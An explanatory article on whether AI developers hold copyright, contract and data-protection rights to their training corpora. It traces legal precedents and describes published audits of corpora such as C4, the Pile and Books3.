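# Training-data provenance and consent: whether AI developers have rights to the data used to train chatbots

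## What chatbots are trained on and whose permission may be needed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text called the training corpus. Most of it comes from the open web, from sources such as news reports, forum posts, software manuals, academic papers and obituaries. Some developers have also taken whole books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books or papers without the rights holders' permission. Hardly any of the people who wrote this material agreed to its use in a chatbot, and since the early 2020s authors, publishers, regulators and parents have been arguing with developers over whether developers needed permission.

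Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who made it, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. Consent is permission given before use by the person entitled to give it, so someone who failed to object has not consented. In practice, consent depends on provenance, because a developer who has lost track of who wrote a text cannot ask that person for permission.

A developer may need more than one person's permission to use a web page, because different people can have claims on it under different branches of law. Those claims arise when somebody copies the text or handles information about a person.

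### From web page to chatbot

Commercial developers publish little about their training data. Even when a company lets anyone download a model, it often leaves out the exact data mixture, the filtering steps and the rejected sources, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give counts for nearly every stage.

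Collecting web data starts with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. Many developers don't run their own and instead download pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied billions of them and gives them away. The Allen Institute downloaded 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents in total, so both organisations had made a copy of every page. For academic papers, the institute used its own crawler, which collected 238 million PDFs. The crawler identified itself to the sites it visited, did not go behind paywalls, and obeyed robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that a site's owner asks crawlers not to fetch.

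Crawling nearly always involves personal data as well, meaning information about an identifiable person, because web pages are full of names. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies as soon as a scraper collects or stores such information. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines describe scraping as large-scale processing that often happens without the knowledge of the people concerned.

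Most of what a crawler collects never reaches the model. The Olmo team's filters threw out spam, adult sites, pages of symbols or repetition and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents; removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. Each pass produces another version of the collection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the fullest official account of how training meets American copyright law, treats the downloads, format conversions and filtered subsets alike as copies. It adds that deleting them after training makes no difference to whether the copying infringed. (The office advises Congress and cannot bind a court. Its report was still a pre-publication version in July 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), a law firm's briefing.)

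Filtering also makes provenance harder to trace. The Copyright Office observes that software used to remove menus and "like" counters from a page can also remove the author's name and the copyright notice. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-identical documents on several sites, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, which may not be the original publisher's.

The team also screened the PDFs for private information. A language model read the first page of each document and flagged sensitive details, and a second pass identified the type of document. The team then considered whether documents of that type are meant for the public. They kept a conference paper that listed its authors' names and employers, but removed a bank statement with the same details. The screen removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage. It was a sensible precaution, though under the GDPR, searching documents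 for personal data to delete it also counts as processing personal data.

The resulting corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Common Crawl pages supplied 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together only 0.04%. Other corpora are larger. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a mid-sized model, describes one of 20.7 trillion tokens, drawn from web crawls, code, PDFs and machine-generated text.

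In pre-training, the model goes through the corpus predicting each token from those before it. In the Copyright Office's example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model is given "There are few" and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software compares this prediction with what Jane Austen wrote and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "people" becomes a little more likely next time. Through repeated adjustments across the whole corpus, the model learns grammar, facts and style. This process requires more copies of the text, including one on fast storage and temporary ones in memory as the text is processed in batches.

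Whether the finished weights are a further copy is disputed. Google told the office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and publishers replied with examples of models reproducing text word for word. The office concluded that weights count as a copy where the model has memorised substantial protected wording, meaning it has stored the wording closely enough to reproduce it, so the answer depends on the model and the work. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and developers repeat the data they value. The Olmo team, for example, allowed its best-rated web pages to appear up to seven times. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) takes a similar approach to privacy law. It says regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that a model is not anonymous if people can extract that data from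 it.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but converses poorly, so developers train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Some contain questions and good answers written for the purpose, often by paid contractors whose contracts give the developer the rights. This material usually has the clearest provenance. Other material is adapted from earlier sources. Between pre-training and this final stage, the Olmo team used a dataset of 100 billion tokens, more than half of it synthetic (generated by software). One component consists of question-and-answer pairs made from Reddit material. A forum user's advice may therefore reach the model in words that no person wrote, which makes its author harder to trace.

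Users' conversations with chatbots are another source. OpenAI's help pages, which the Copyright Office quotes, state that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Besides the user's own writing, a conversation may contain a colleague's report that the user pasted in and an account of a relative's illness. Storing that conversation for training copies all of this material and processes personal data about both the user and the relative, but only the user is offered the opt-out.

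### Who has a claim, and to what

Writing on European data law, Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) say that one collection of data can fall under several legal regimes, including privacy and data protection, copyright, database rights and proposed new rights in data itself. Four kinds of claim matter most for chatbots.

Copyright belongs to authors, or to whoever has acquired it from them, and it covers original wording but not facts. The US Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist*, a case about a telephone directory, limits infringement to copying the original elements of a work, so anyone may report that a bridge collapsed on Tuesday once a newspaper has broken the story. Developers rely on this limit. Meta told the Copyright Office that training identifies patterns of language across a broad body of text and does not set out to reproduce protected expression. But a model learns the facts in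 an article from a copy of the whole article, so the developer would still have to account for that copying even if the finished model kept only facts.

A website's operator may have a contract claim even if it owns none of the site's content. Many sites forbid automated copying in their terms of use. But a contract binds only those who entered into it, and lawyers can dispute whether one exists when a crawler never clicks "I agree." Any contract would bind whoever ran the crawler, but a developer who later downloads the page from Common Crawl has never dealt with the site. A robots.txt file is weaker on its face because it is only a request, though a statute can give it legal force.

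Unlike copyright, data protection law gives rights to the person a text describes, regardless of who wrote it, and it covers plain facts about them. It applies even to information that is already public. A developer could hold a valid copyright licence for a biography and still have to tell the book's living subject how it uses her data.

Schools, hospitals and employers hold information that people had little choice about handing over. Under education and privacy law, a school has duties to its pupils that limit what it may share with a software company. A school may own the copyright in a teacher's worksheet, but that ownership does not entitle it to upload the answers pupils wrote on it.

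### What a developer can point to

The phrase "owning data" blurs distinctions that matter in court. A company can own the disk that stores a novel without owning any rights in the novel. A copyright owner can permit or forbid copying. A licence gives the owner's permission within set terms, so a licence to display an article to subscribers may not cover training. A developer with neither the copyright nor a licence can still rely on an exception, a rule that makes copying lawful without the owner's permission. None of these provides the separate legal basis that the GDPR requires for processing information about people, even in text the developer wrote itself.

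This list leaves out "publicly available". The Copyright Office cautions that developers may use the phrase to mean only "on the internet", which describes both an openly licensed encyclopedia article and a pirated novel.

In the United States the exception that matters is fair use, a doctrine that judges developed and Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act. It requires courts to consider four factors:

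1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was, in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, without a fixed formula, and the party that did the copying must prove that its use was fair. Much of the dispute over the first factor is about whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original. The answer can change between stages of a model's development. Copying an article to teach a model general English and copying it again later so that the model can write in the same genre may be separate uses, and the Copyright Office says each needs its own analysis.

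Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning analysis by computer, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use.

The GDPR similarly bars anyone from processing personal data without one of the legal bases it lists. Consent is one of these, and the EDPB stresses that no basis ranks above another. Consent is impractical for crawling because a crawler has no way to ask the millions of people whose names it collects. *Caught in the web*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, interprets the 2026 draft guidelines as almost ruling out consent and identifies legitimate interests as the most likely basis. That basis requires balancing the developer's interest against the rights of the people concerned.

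These rules differ in who has to act. Under opt-in consent, the developer has to ask first and can't use the data unless the person agrees. Under an opt-out, the developer can use the data unless the author or user finds out and objects in time. The EU mining exception works this way for copyright, as does the ChatGPT setting for conversations. Notice is weaker than either, because it only tells people what will happen and leaves them to accept it or go elsewhere. Only opt-in is consent in the sense defined above, though companies sometimes describe all three as giving users control.

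### One news page and the people on it

Suppose a newspaper in Cork reports on its website that the local hospital will close a ward. A staff reporter wrote the article, which names a nurse and describes her part in the dispute over the closure. One of the forty comments below the article is a man's three-paragraph account of his sister's treatment in the ward. In another, a teacher uses the school's account to post a pupil's poem about the ward. Common Crawl copies the page, and an American developer downloads the copy and trains a chatbot on it.

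The newspaper can object to the copying of the report, because an employer normally owns the copyright in its staff's work, but it cannot object to anyone learning that the ward is closing. The law that applies depends largely on where the copying took place. Copies made in the United States are judged under fair use. Copies made in the EU are judged under the mining exception, and there the newspaper's position would be much stronger if it had reserved its rights. The newspaper might also complain that the crawler broke its terms of use, but that complaint is against Common Crawl.

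A reader who posts a three-paragraph comment on a news site owns the copyright in it, although a one-word comment is too short to be protected. News sites usually take a non-exclusive licence that lets them publish readers' comments. Whether they can also supply the comments to an AI company depends on the terms of the licence. In the United States, the holder of a non-exclusive licence cannot sue over copying, so a news site might be unable to sell the comments or take legal action if someone copies them.

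The nurse has no copyright claim because she wrote nothing, but she can object under the GDPR because the page contains personal data about her. The sister can also object, and her objection is probably the most serious because the regulation gives health information special protection. She may not know that the comment exists. The pupil owns the copyright in the poem and has a data-protection claim if the post identifies her. She also has a grievance against the school, which published her work despite its duty to look after it.

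A licence from the newspaper would cover its report, but it would cover the comments only if the site's terms let the paper sublicense them. The newspaper cannot waive the rights of the nurse or the sister. The man can consent to the use of his own words and data, but he cannot consent for his sister. The school's agreement might not bind the pupil. A court ruling that the training was fair use would defeat the American copyright claims but would not resolve any GDPR complaint. A regulator's finding that the developer had a sound legal basis for processing personal data would not resolve the newspaper's copyright claim.

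The newspaper could instead try to keep crawlers out altogether. But if another site has republished the story and allows crawlers, a filter that keeps the most recently crawled duplicate may well keep that site's copy.

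## Before 2019: courts and lawmakers accept copying for analysis

When developers began scraping the web for language models, no American court had ruled on whether they could train a model on copyrighted text. Their lawyers had to rely on older cases in which someone had copied whole works for a computer to analyse and the public saw little or none of the copies. Federal appeals courts decided four such cases between 1992 and 2015, and the copier won on the main issue each time. These courts rank below the Supreme Court, and their rulings bind only trial courts in their own regions.

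### Taking a video game apart

Around 1990 the games publisher Accolade wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. It considered taking a licence but decided against it because Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Instead, its engineers bought a console and three Sega cartridges. The cartridges held object code, which people cannot read, so the engineers converted it into readable form, printed it out and looked for what the three programs had in common. They then wrote a manual on how a game has to communicate with the console, and Accolade used it to adapt its own games. Accolade's employees said those games contained at most about 25 bytes of Sega's code.

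In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (Reinhardt, 1992), Accolade argued that only the finished product should count as infringement. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected this because the Copyright Act does not distinguish between copies by the stage at which they are made. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's intermediate copies, so those need a legal justification too.

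The court accepted Accolade's fair use defense. Copyright does not protect the functional parts of a program, but nobody could study those parts without copying the code, so a ban on copying would have given Sega a monopoly over material Congress had left unprotected. The court held that disassembling code is fair use only if there is no other way to reach the unprotected parts and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Sega could still sue over the finished games.

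### The pupils who objected to Turnitin

In the next case, four high-school pupils sued iParadigms, the company that ran Turnitin. The service compares a pupil's essay with web pages, journal articles and earlier pupils' essays, and reports how much of it seems unoriginal. Schools could also choose to have Turnitin archive their pupils' essays for later comparisons. At the time of the suit, about 7,000 institutions subscribed, and their students submitted about 125,000 papers a day.

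Two of the pupils attended a school in Virginia and two a school in Arizona. Both schools had chosen archiving and, according to the complaint, gave a zero to anyone who did not submit work through Turnitin. To submit an essay, a pupil had to click "I Agree" under terms that allowed no changes and ruled out any liability for damages connected with the site. Three of the pupils clicked, but they put a disclaimer on their essays objecting to the archiving. Turnitin archived the essays anyway, as the schools had asked. (The fourth pupil uploaded his with a university password that the pupils' lawyer had found online. The lawyer had also registered the copyright in each essay shortly beforehand, so this was something of a test case.)

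The trial judge held that the pupils had made a binding contract and that their disclaimers did not alter it. The school had pressured them to agree, but he saw no evidence that iParadigms had coerced them. Minors can normally cancel a contract, but he would not let the pupils do so while they kept its benefits, including credit for the essays.

Writing for the Fourth Circuit in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, Traxler (2009) avoided the contract question and decided the appeal on fair use. The law firm Proskauer noted in *Are Clickwrap Agreements with Minors Enforceable* (2009) that this left the trial judge's contract ruling intact.

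The pupils argued that the archive could not be transformative because Turnitin stored their essays whole and added nothing to them. Traxler answered that a new purpose is enough, and that detecting plagiarism had nothing to do with what the essays expressed. It did not matter that Turnitin missed paraphrases and some word-for-word copying, because a use can have a new purpose without achieving it perfectly. Some of the work was unpublished fiction and poetry, which copyright usually protects most strongly, but no iParadigms employee had read it, and the company had sent it only to the pupil's instructor.

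The pupils' best argument about the market was that archiving would make their essays harder to sell to other students. Websites did buy and sell such essays, and Traxler accepted that the archive might well hurt that trade. But the pupils had testified that they would never sell to cheats. More importantly for later cases, the archive reduced demand for the essays without offering buyers a replacement, and Traxler held that copyright does not protect against that kind of harm. The court also dismissed as speculation the pupils' fear that a college or magazine using Turnitin would mistake their own work for plagiarism. The judges did not consider whether anyone might pay for the essays as data.

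The ruling covers only archiving. The pupils had also alleged that Turnitin would send whole essays to other subscribers on request, but they had no evidence that it had sent theirs. The case is therefore a poor precedent for a chatbot that repeats a pupil's essay to strangers. It also does not affect the education and privacy rules that now restrict what schools may hand over for training.

### Searching inside books

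Starting in 2004, Google scanned the collections of major research libraries without asking the authors. The libraries received copies, and many pooled theirs in HathiTrust, a digital library of more than ten million works. Anyone could search it for a word, but for a copyrighted book the results normally showed only page numbers and the number of hits on each page.

In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit called full-text search a "quintessentially transformative use". The search returned lists of page numbers, which neither resemble a book nor replace one, and the libraries had to copy every book in full to make it work. The authors argued that each scan was a lost opportunity to sell a licence for searching. The court replied that lost licence fees count against fair use only when the use substitutes for the original. If training is like search, authors could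 not object to lost training licences either.

The judges said that usefulness alone does not make a use transformative. HathiTrust also gave the full text of books to people who could not read print. The court held that this was not transformative, because those readers wanted the books for the purpose the authors intended, but that it was fair use for other reasons. The court expressly left room for future claims on different facts.

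Google's own service was harder to defend, since Google was a business and showed some of the text. Google had scanned more than 20 million books by the time the Second Circuit decided *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). A search displayed up to three "snippets", each usually an eighth of a page, and repeating the search brought up the same three. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted, and it removed any book from snippet view if the rights holder asked. Researchers working for the plaintiffs' lawyers ran searches for weeks to see how much of the plaintiffs' books they could recover. They never recovered as much as 16% of any book, and most of what they found was scattered fragments.

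The court found fair use because Google was supplying information about the books and the snippets were no real substitute for them. It accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but often the reader would only have wanted a fact that copyright doesn't protect, such as the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio.

The judges approved the service only as it then operated. They said that showing a coherent block amounting to 16% of a book would raise "a very different question", and that the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had opened the full scans to the public. Poor security could also have undermined the defence, because a leak of the scans might destroy the market for the books. The authors asked the Supreme Court to decide whether verbatim copying for a "non-expressive purpose" can be transformative at all. On April 18, 2016, the justices declined to hear the case,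 according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc*. Their refusal left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

### Scraping public pages

Scrapers may also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids access to a computer "without authorization". The leading case on public web pages began in 2017, when LinkedIn ordered hiQ Labs to stop copying its members' public profiles. hiQ sold analyses of these profiles to business clients, according to the law firm ZwillGen in *Ninth Circuit Says It Again* (2022). hiQ sued for the right to continue and won a court order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it.

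The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order again in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022). It reasoned that the act concerns pages behind a barrier such as a password, not pages that anyone can open. But the order was temporary, pending trial, so hiQ only had to raise serious questions about the law. The court also held that LinkedIn had no protected property interest in the profiles because members still owned them, according to *Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog. The members were not parties to the case.

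LinkedIn did better with its user agreement. In autumn 2022 the trial court concluded that the agreement clearly and enforceably prohibited unauthorised scraping and fake accounts. According to LexBlog, LinkedIn won outright over the fake accounts used by hiQ's contractors, but the scraping claim still depended on LinkedIn's own behaviour. Orrick (2022), the law firm that represented LinkedIn, explains that hiQ had talked openly about scraping at conferences that LinkedIn executives attended, so LinkedIn might have waived its right to object.

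The companies settled before a trial could decide that. In hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It also had to delete the profile data and the software it had built to collect and analyse that data. The court approved the terms that December. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that they set no precedent because they record an agreement between two companies. Still, the case showed developers that scraping a page can breach a contract even when hacking law allows it.

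### Japan and the EU put permission into statute

American developers had to infer from court rulings that they could copy works for analysis. Japan's parliament explicitly permitted it in 2018 by adding Article 30-4 to the Copyright Act, effective January 1, 2019. In April 2019 the EU adopted Directive 2019/790, which required member states to add two exceptions for text and data mining to their national laws by June 2021. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

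| | Japan, Article 30-4 | EU, Article 3 | EU, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Anyone | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Any purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments the work expresses; data analysis is a listed example | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose, including profit |
| Access to the work | No express condition | The miner must have lawful access | The work must be lawfully accessible |
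| Can the owner refuse? | No express right to, but the exception does not cover uses that unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests | No, and a contract cannot override the exception | Yes, by expressly reserving the right |
| Keeping the copies | To the extent necessary | For research, including checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |

The exception in Article 30-4 depends on why somebody copies a work. It covers purposes other than enjoyment, such as counting the words in a novel rather than reading it for pleasure. A developer that copies novels so that its model can recite them to users would struggle to qualify.

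In the EU, a chatbot company will normally have to rely on Article 4, because Article 3 covers bodies such as universities and non-profit institutes. Lawful access includes a subscription, an open licence or a page that is free to read online, so either article is unlikely to cover a pirated novel in a shadow library. To exclude a work from Article 4, the rights holder must reserve the right to mine it "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. According to the directive's preamble, the rights holder can do this in a site's metadata or its terms and conditions. The definition of mining predates chatbots, and European courts have since had to decide how far it covers training them.

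### Whether a chatbot is like a search engine

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has written since 2009 about technologies that must copy works to analyse them. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, written for the litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) draws a single principle from the four copyright cases. Under this principle, technical copying that does not communicate an author's original expression to a new audience does not replace the original, so it is fair use unless it causes some significant harm to the market. Training seems to fit, because nobody reads the copies in a training corpus and the model learns statistical patterns from them. Google's scans also supported a tool that charted how often words appeared in books over the centuries, and the Second Circuit counted that in Google's favour.

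The usual reply is that a chatbot can replace a work that a search tool would only point to. Courts approved image search partly because its thumbnails showed users where to find the originals, as Authors Alliance recounted in *HathiTrust Wins Big Victory for Authors in Authors Guild Case* (2014). A chatbot asked for a lasagne recipe supplies one, so the user has less reason to open a cookbook. Google switched off snippets for cookbooks to avoid this kind of substitution. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the court hearing the OpenAI cases that the book-search, image-search and reverse-engineering rulings are all distinguishable from AI training.

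Replacing a book is not always a copyright harm, however. If a chatbot gives the year of Roosevelt's illness in its own words, it takes nothing that the biographer owns. Sega lost its argument about competition because the Ninth Circuit distinguished between usurping the market for a work and entering the market for works of the same type. That distinction helps developers whose chatbots write new stories, but the help is limited because Reinhardt relied on the fact that players usually buy more than one game, and Accolade had released only a handful. A chatbot can produce rival texts in almost unlimited numbers, so under the theory of market dilution, it may harm authors by flooding the market even if it copies no passage.

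Language models also use text differently from Turnitin, which matched strings of characters and would have worked just as well on gibberish. They need good prose because they learn how writers choose and arrange their words, and the Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report that this made it wrong to call training non-expressive. Sag responds that the use should be judged by what the model outputs under realistic conditions. This is the better reading of the older cases, since they depended on what reached the public, and copyright does not protect grammar or style. But it makes the defence depend on the chatbot's output. Google won with strict limits on what users could see, and a developer whose model reproduces long passages of a novel cannot claim the same protection for them.

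The four cases also do not help a developer that started with pirated books. Accolade bought its cartridges, the libraries supplied books from their own collections, and the pupils uploaded their essays themselves, though unwillingly. Even Sag accepts that lawful access may sometimes matter when a court weighs harm to the market.

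## 2019 to 2022: how the training corpora were assembled, and what audits found in them

Training language models required far more text than anyone could buy or borrow item by item, so developers gathered most of it from copies that other people had put online. Some developers published their corpora, and researchers have since audited them to see what text they contain and who agreed to its use.

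### The main corpora

Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and each monthly snapshot typically contains terabytes of data. Much of this data is junk, so a developer's main decision is which pages to keep.

OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and treated their upvotes as a sign of quality. OpenAI did not release WebText, but EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, built an imitation called OpenWebText2. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), the group collected every link posted on Reddit up to April 2020 and dropped those with a combined score below three.

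Google built its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, known as C4, by filtering a snapshot of the web with mechanical rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the main ones. The filters deleted any line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also deleted whole pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained a word from a list of "bad" words, or were not identified as English by a language detector. About a third of the English pages in the snapshot remained. Google published the scripts for rebuilding C4 but not the text, and running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues put a public copy online.

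EleutherAI thought web pages alone were too narrow a source of training data. Its corpus, the Pile, combined 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and half a million emails that federal investigators had obtained from the bankrupt energy company Enron. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain that they repeated the sources they considered best, so one pass through the corpus included Wikipedia three times.

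| Corpus | Built by | Source of the text | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | EleutherAI | Pages linked from Reddit | 17 million documents, 63 GiB |
| C4 | Google | Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot | 365 million documents, 156 billion tokens |
| Books3 | Shawn Presser, an independent developer | The shadow library Bibliotik | 196,640 books, 101 GiB |
| The Pile | EleutherAI | 22 sources, including Common Crawl, OpenWebText2 and Books3 | 211 million documents, 825 GiB |

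### Books from shadow libraries

Developers prize books because their length gives a model practice at keeping a story or an argument going over many pages. EleutherAI wanted books in the Pile for this reason. It took about 28,600 books from before 1919 from Project Gutenberg, and modern published books from Books3.

Presser made Books3 from a copy of everything on Bibliotik, a members-only site for exchanging book files. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that Books3 consists almost entirely of copyrighted works. Once it was part of the Pile, other developers could get it without visiting a shadow library. The datasheet lists Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a 2021 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, among the models trained on data that included Books3.

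Library Genesis (LibGen) and Z-Library are far larger than Bibliotik. Each offers millions of books and papers, and anyone can search them. Neither is among the Pile's listed sources. Their books reached chatbot developers by direct download instead: court records later showed that Anthropic and Meta had copied books in bulk from LibGen, and that Anthropic had also taken a copy of Z-Library's collection. (American judges first ruled on the legal effect of this in 2025.)

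EleutherAI defended its own copying as fair use, arguing that it was non-commercial and transformative. A company selling access to a model trained on the Pile cannot rely on the non-commercial argument. EleutherAI also argued in the datasheet that heavy processing left no copyrighted text in the Pile "in its original form". That is a weak defence for Books3, because stripping the formatting from a novel leaves its protected wording intact.

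Gao and colleagues graded all 22 sources on whether the text was public, whether they had obtained it in line with the host's terms of service, and whether its authors had consented. They counted doubtful cases as lacking consent. Twelve sources passed the consent test, and these make up about 46% of the training mix by the published weights. Five sources, including Books3 and OpenWebText2, failed on both terms of service and consent and make up another quarter.

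Even 46% is a generous estimate. The team counted authors as consenting if they could reasonably have expected uses "such as research", so a programmer who answered a question on the forum Stack Exchange in 2012 counts as consenting. She had agreed to let others reuse her answer, but nobody had asked her about training a commercial chatbot. Their definition of "public" excluded material available only through torrents, a form of file sharing, but they still marked Books3 as public, presumably because Presser's copy was easy to find by then.

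### How a page loses its author, date and licence

If the Cork newspaper's page about the hospital ward was in the snapshot Google used, Common Crawl had saved the page's full code, its web address and the time of the copy. At that point, anyone could still see who wrote the article, when the paper published it and what the copyright notice said.

C4's line filter would then have removed most of this. A byline such as "By Aoife Daly", a date and a short copyright notice all lack a full stop at the end, so the filter would delete them. The paragraphs about the ward end in full stops and would stay. In the comments, the filter would delete the username of the man who described his sister's treatment but keep his description. It would also delete most lines of the pupil's poem, since lines of verse often end without punctuation.

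C4 does keep each page's address, so a researcher could return to the newspaper's site and look for the missing details. If the same article were in the Pile, the researcher probably couldn't do even that, because EleutherAI removed metadata and shuffled the documents. Gao and colleagues concede that they cannot tell exactly which texts in the Pile are copyrighted. A user who wants to leave out copyrighted work has to drop an entire component, such as all of Books3.

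Even the publication dates of pages in C4 are hard to recover. Dodge and colleagues took a million addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, had first recorded them. They estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. But the archive had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes first records a page many months after publication. There is no comparable archive for identifying the pages' authors.

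### What Google's filters kept and removed

Dodge and colleagues also found that Google's patent database contributed more text to C4 than any other site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them.

The word list removed much more than obscenity. The team sorted a sample of 100,000 rejected pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Using a program that guesses dialect from wording, the team estimated that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so the exact percentages are doubtful for web pages, but the gap is very wide. Writers were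 not asked whether their pages should be included in C4 or removed from it.

Dodge and colleagues thought C4 probably contained copyrighted text and personal information, but they did not try to measure either, so their audit does not show how much of the corpus needed permission.

### Missing and mistaken licences

Records ought to be better for fine-tuning datasets, the smaller collections that developers use after pre-training, because their creators assembled each one deliberately and usually published it with a paper. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the licences of 1,858 such datasets. They first collected the licence shown for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers find data. Annotators then searched the papers and project pages for a licence that the dataset's creators had attached to the data itself.

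Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence listed. The annotators' search reduced that to about 31%, so in most of these cases a licence existed but the site didn't show it. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites labelled datasets too permissively in 16% to 29% of cases, but these figures include datasets with restrictions that the site left unlabelled. A false label is more dangerous than a missing one, because a developer can see when a label is missing. The team's counts allow a separate estimate of false labels. The creators of 432 datasets had limited them to non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face listed 122 of those, or 28%, as open to commercial use. GitHub did so for 58 and Papers with Code for seven. The team suggests that this usually happened because contributors thought the licence for a project's code also covered its data.

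Licensing practice was improving by the time of the audit. In most years before 2022, at least half of new datasets were released without a licence, but in 2023 only 12% were.

### What a dataset licence can grant

Even a correct licence label may not cover everything in a dataset, because people can license only what they own. Mahari and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose creators took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The creators can license the questions, and perhaps their selection and arrangement of the material, which American law can protect as a compilation. EU law also gives some database makers a separate right. But the paragraphs belong to the Wikipedia contributors who wrote them, so anyone who uses SQuAD also needs to comply with Wikipedia's licence.

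EleutherAI released the Pile under the MIT License, a short standard form that lets people use software for almost any purpose. The licence can cover whatever EleutherAI created, but it gives nobody, even a developer who relied on it, permission to copy the novels in Books3, because EleutherAI never had that permission to pass on.

Mahari and colleagues suggest that developers can often treat a dataset with no licence as commercially usable, depending on how much risk they will accept. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that copyright arises automatically. Creators who own rights in a dataset and say nothing about its use have not given permission, so a developer would need an exception such as fair use. Mahari and colleagues also argue that fair use is less likely to cover fine-tuning data. Training a model on a novel arguably serves a new purpose because the novelist wrote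 it for readers, but a developer who trains a model on questions written for training is using them for their original purpose.

Text generated by other chatbots raises a contractual problem. OpenAI's models helped annotate about 12% of the datasets in the audit, and OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its output to develop competing models. The team counted these terms as a non-commercial licence in its figures. Mahari and colleagues consider it unclear whether OpenAI could enforce the terms against a third party who downloaded the data later.

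### Passports and résumés

The fullest count of personal data comes from an image dataset, DataComp CommonPool. Released in 2023, it lists 12.8 billion pictures with their captions, found through Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. It is meant for training image models, but it draws on the same crawls as chatbots' text corpora. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of it. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal details, then checked the flagged items by eye because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers.

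The auditors found credit cards, passports, driving licences and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. To estimate the number of résumés, they ran a keyword search that returned 3,634 images, 805 of which showed legible and apparently genuine résumés or cover letters. They counted only the 168 they could match to a real person's online profile on at least three details, such as a job title and a university. From that count, they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The true number is probably higher, because the search was in English and many people have no public profile. Some of the résumés also named referees or gave the birth dates of the applicant's children.

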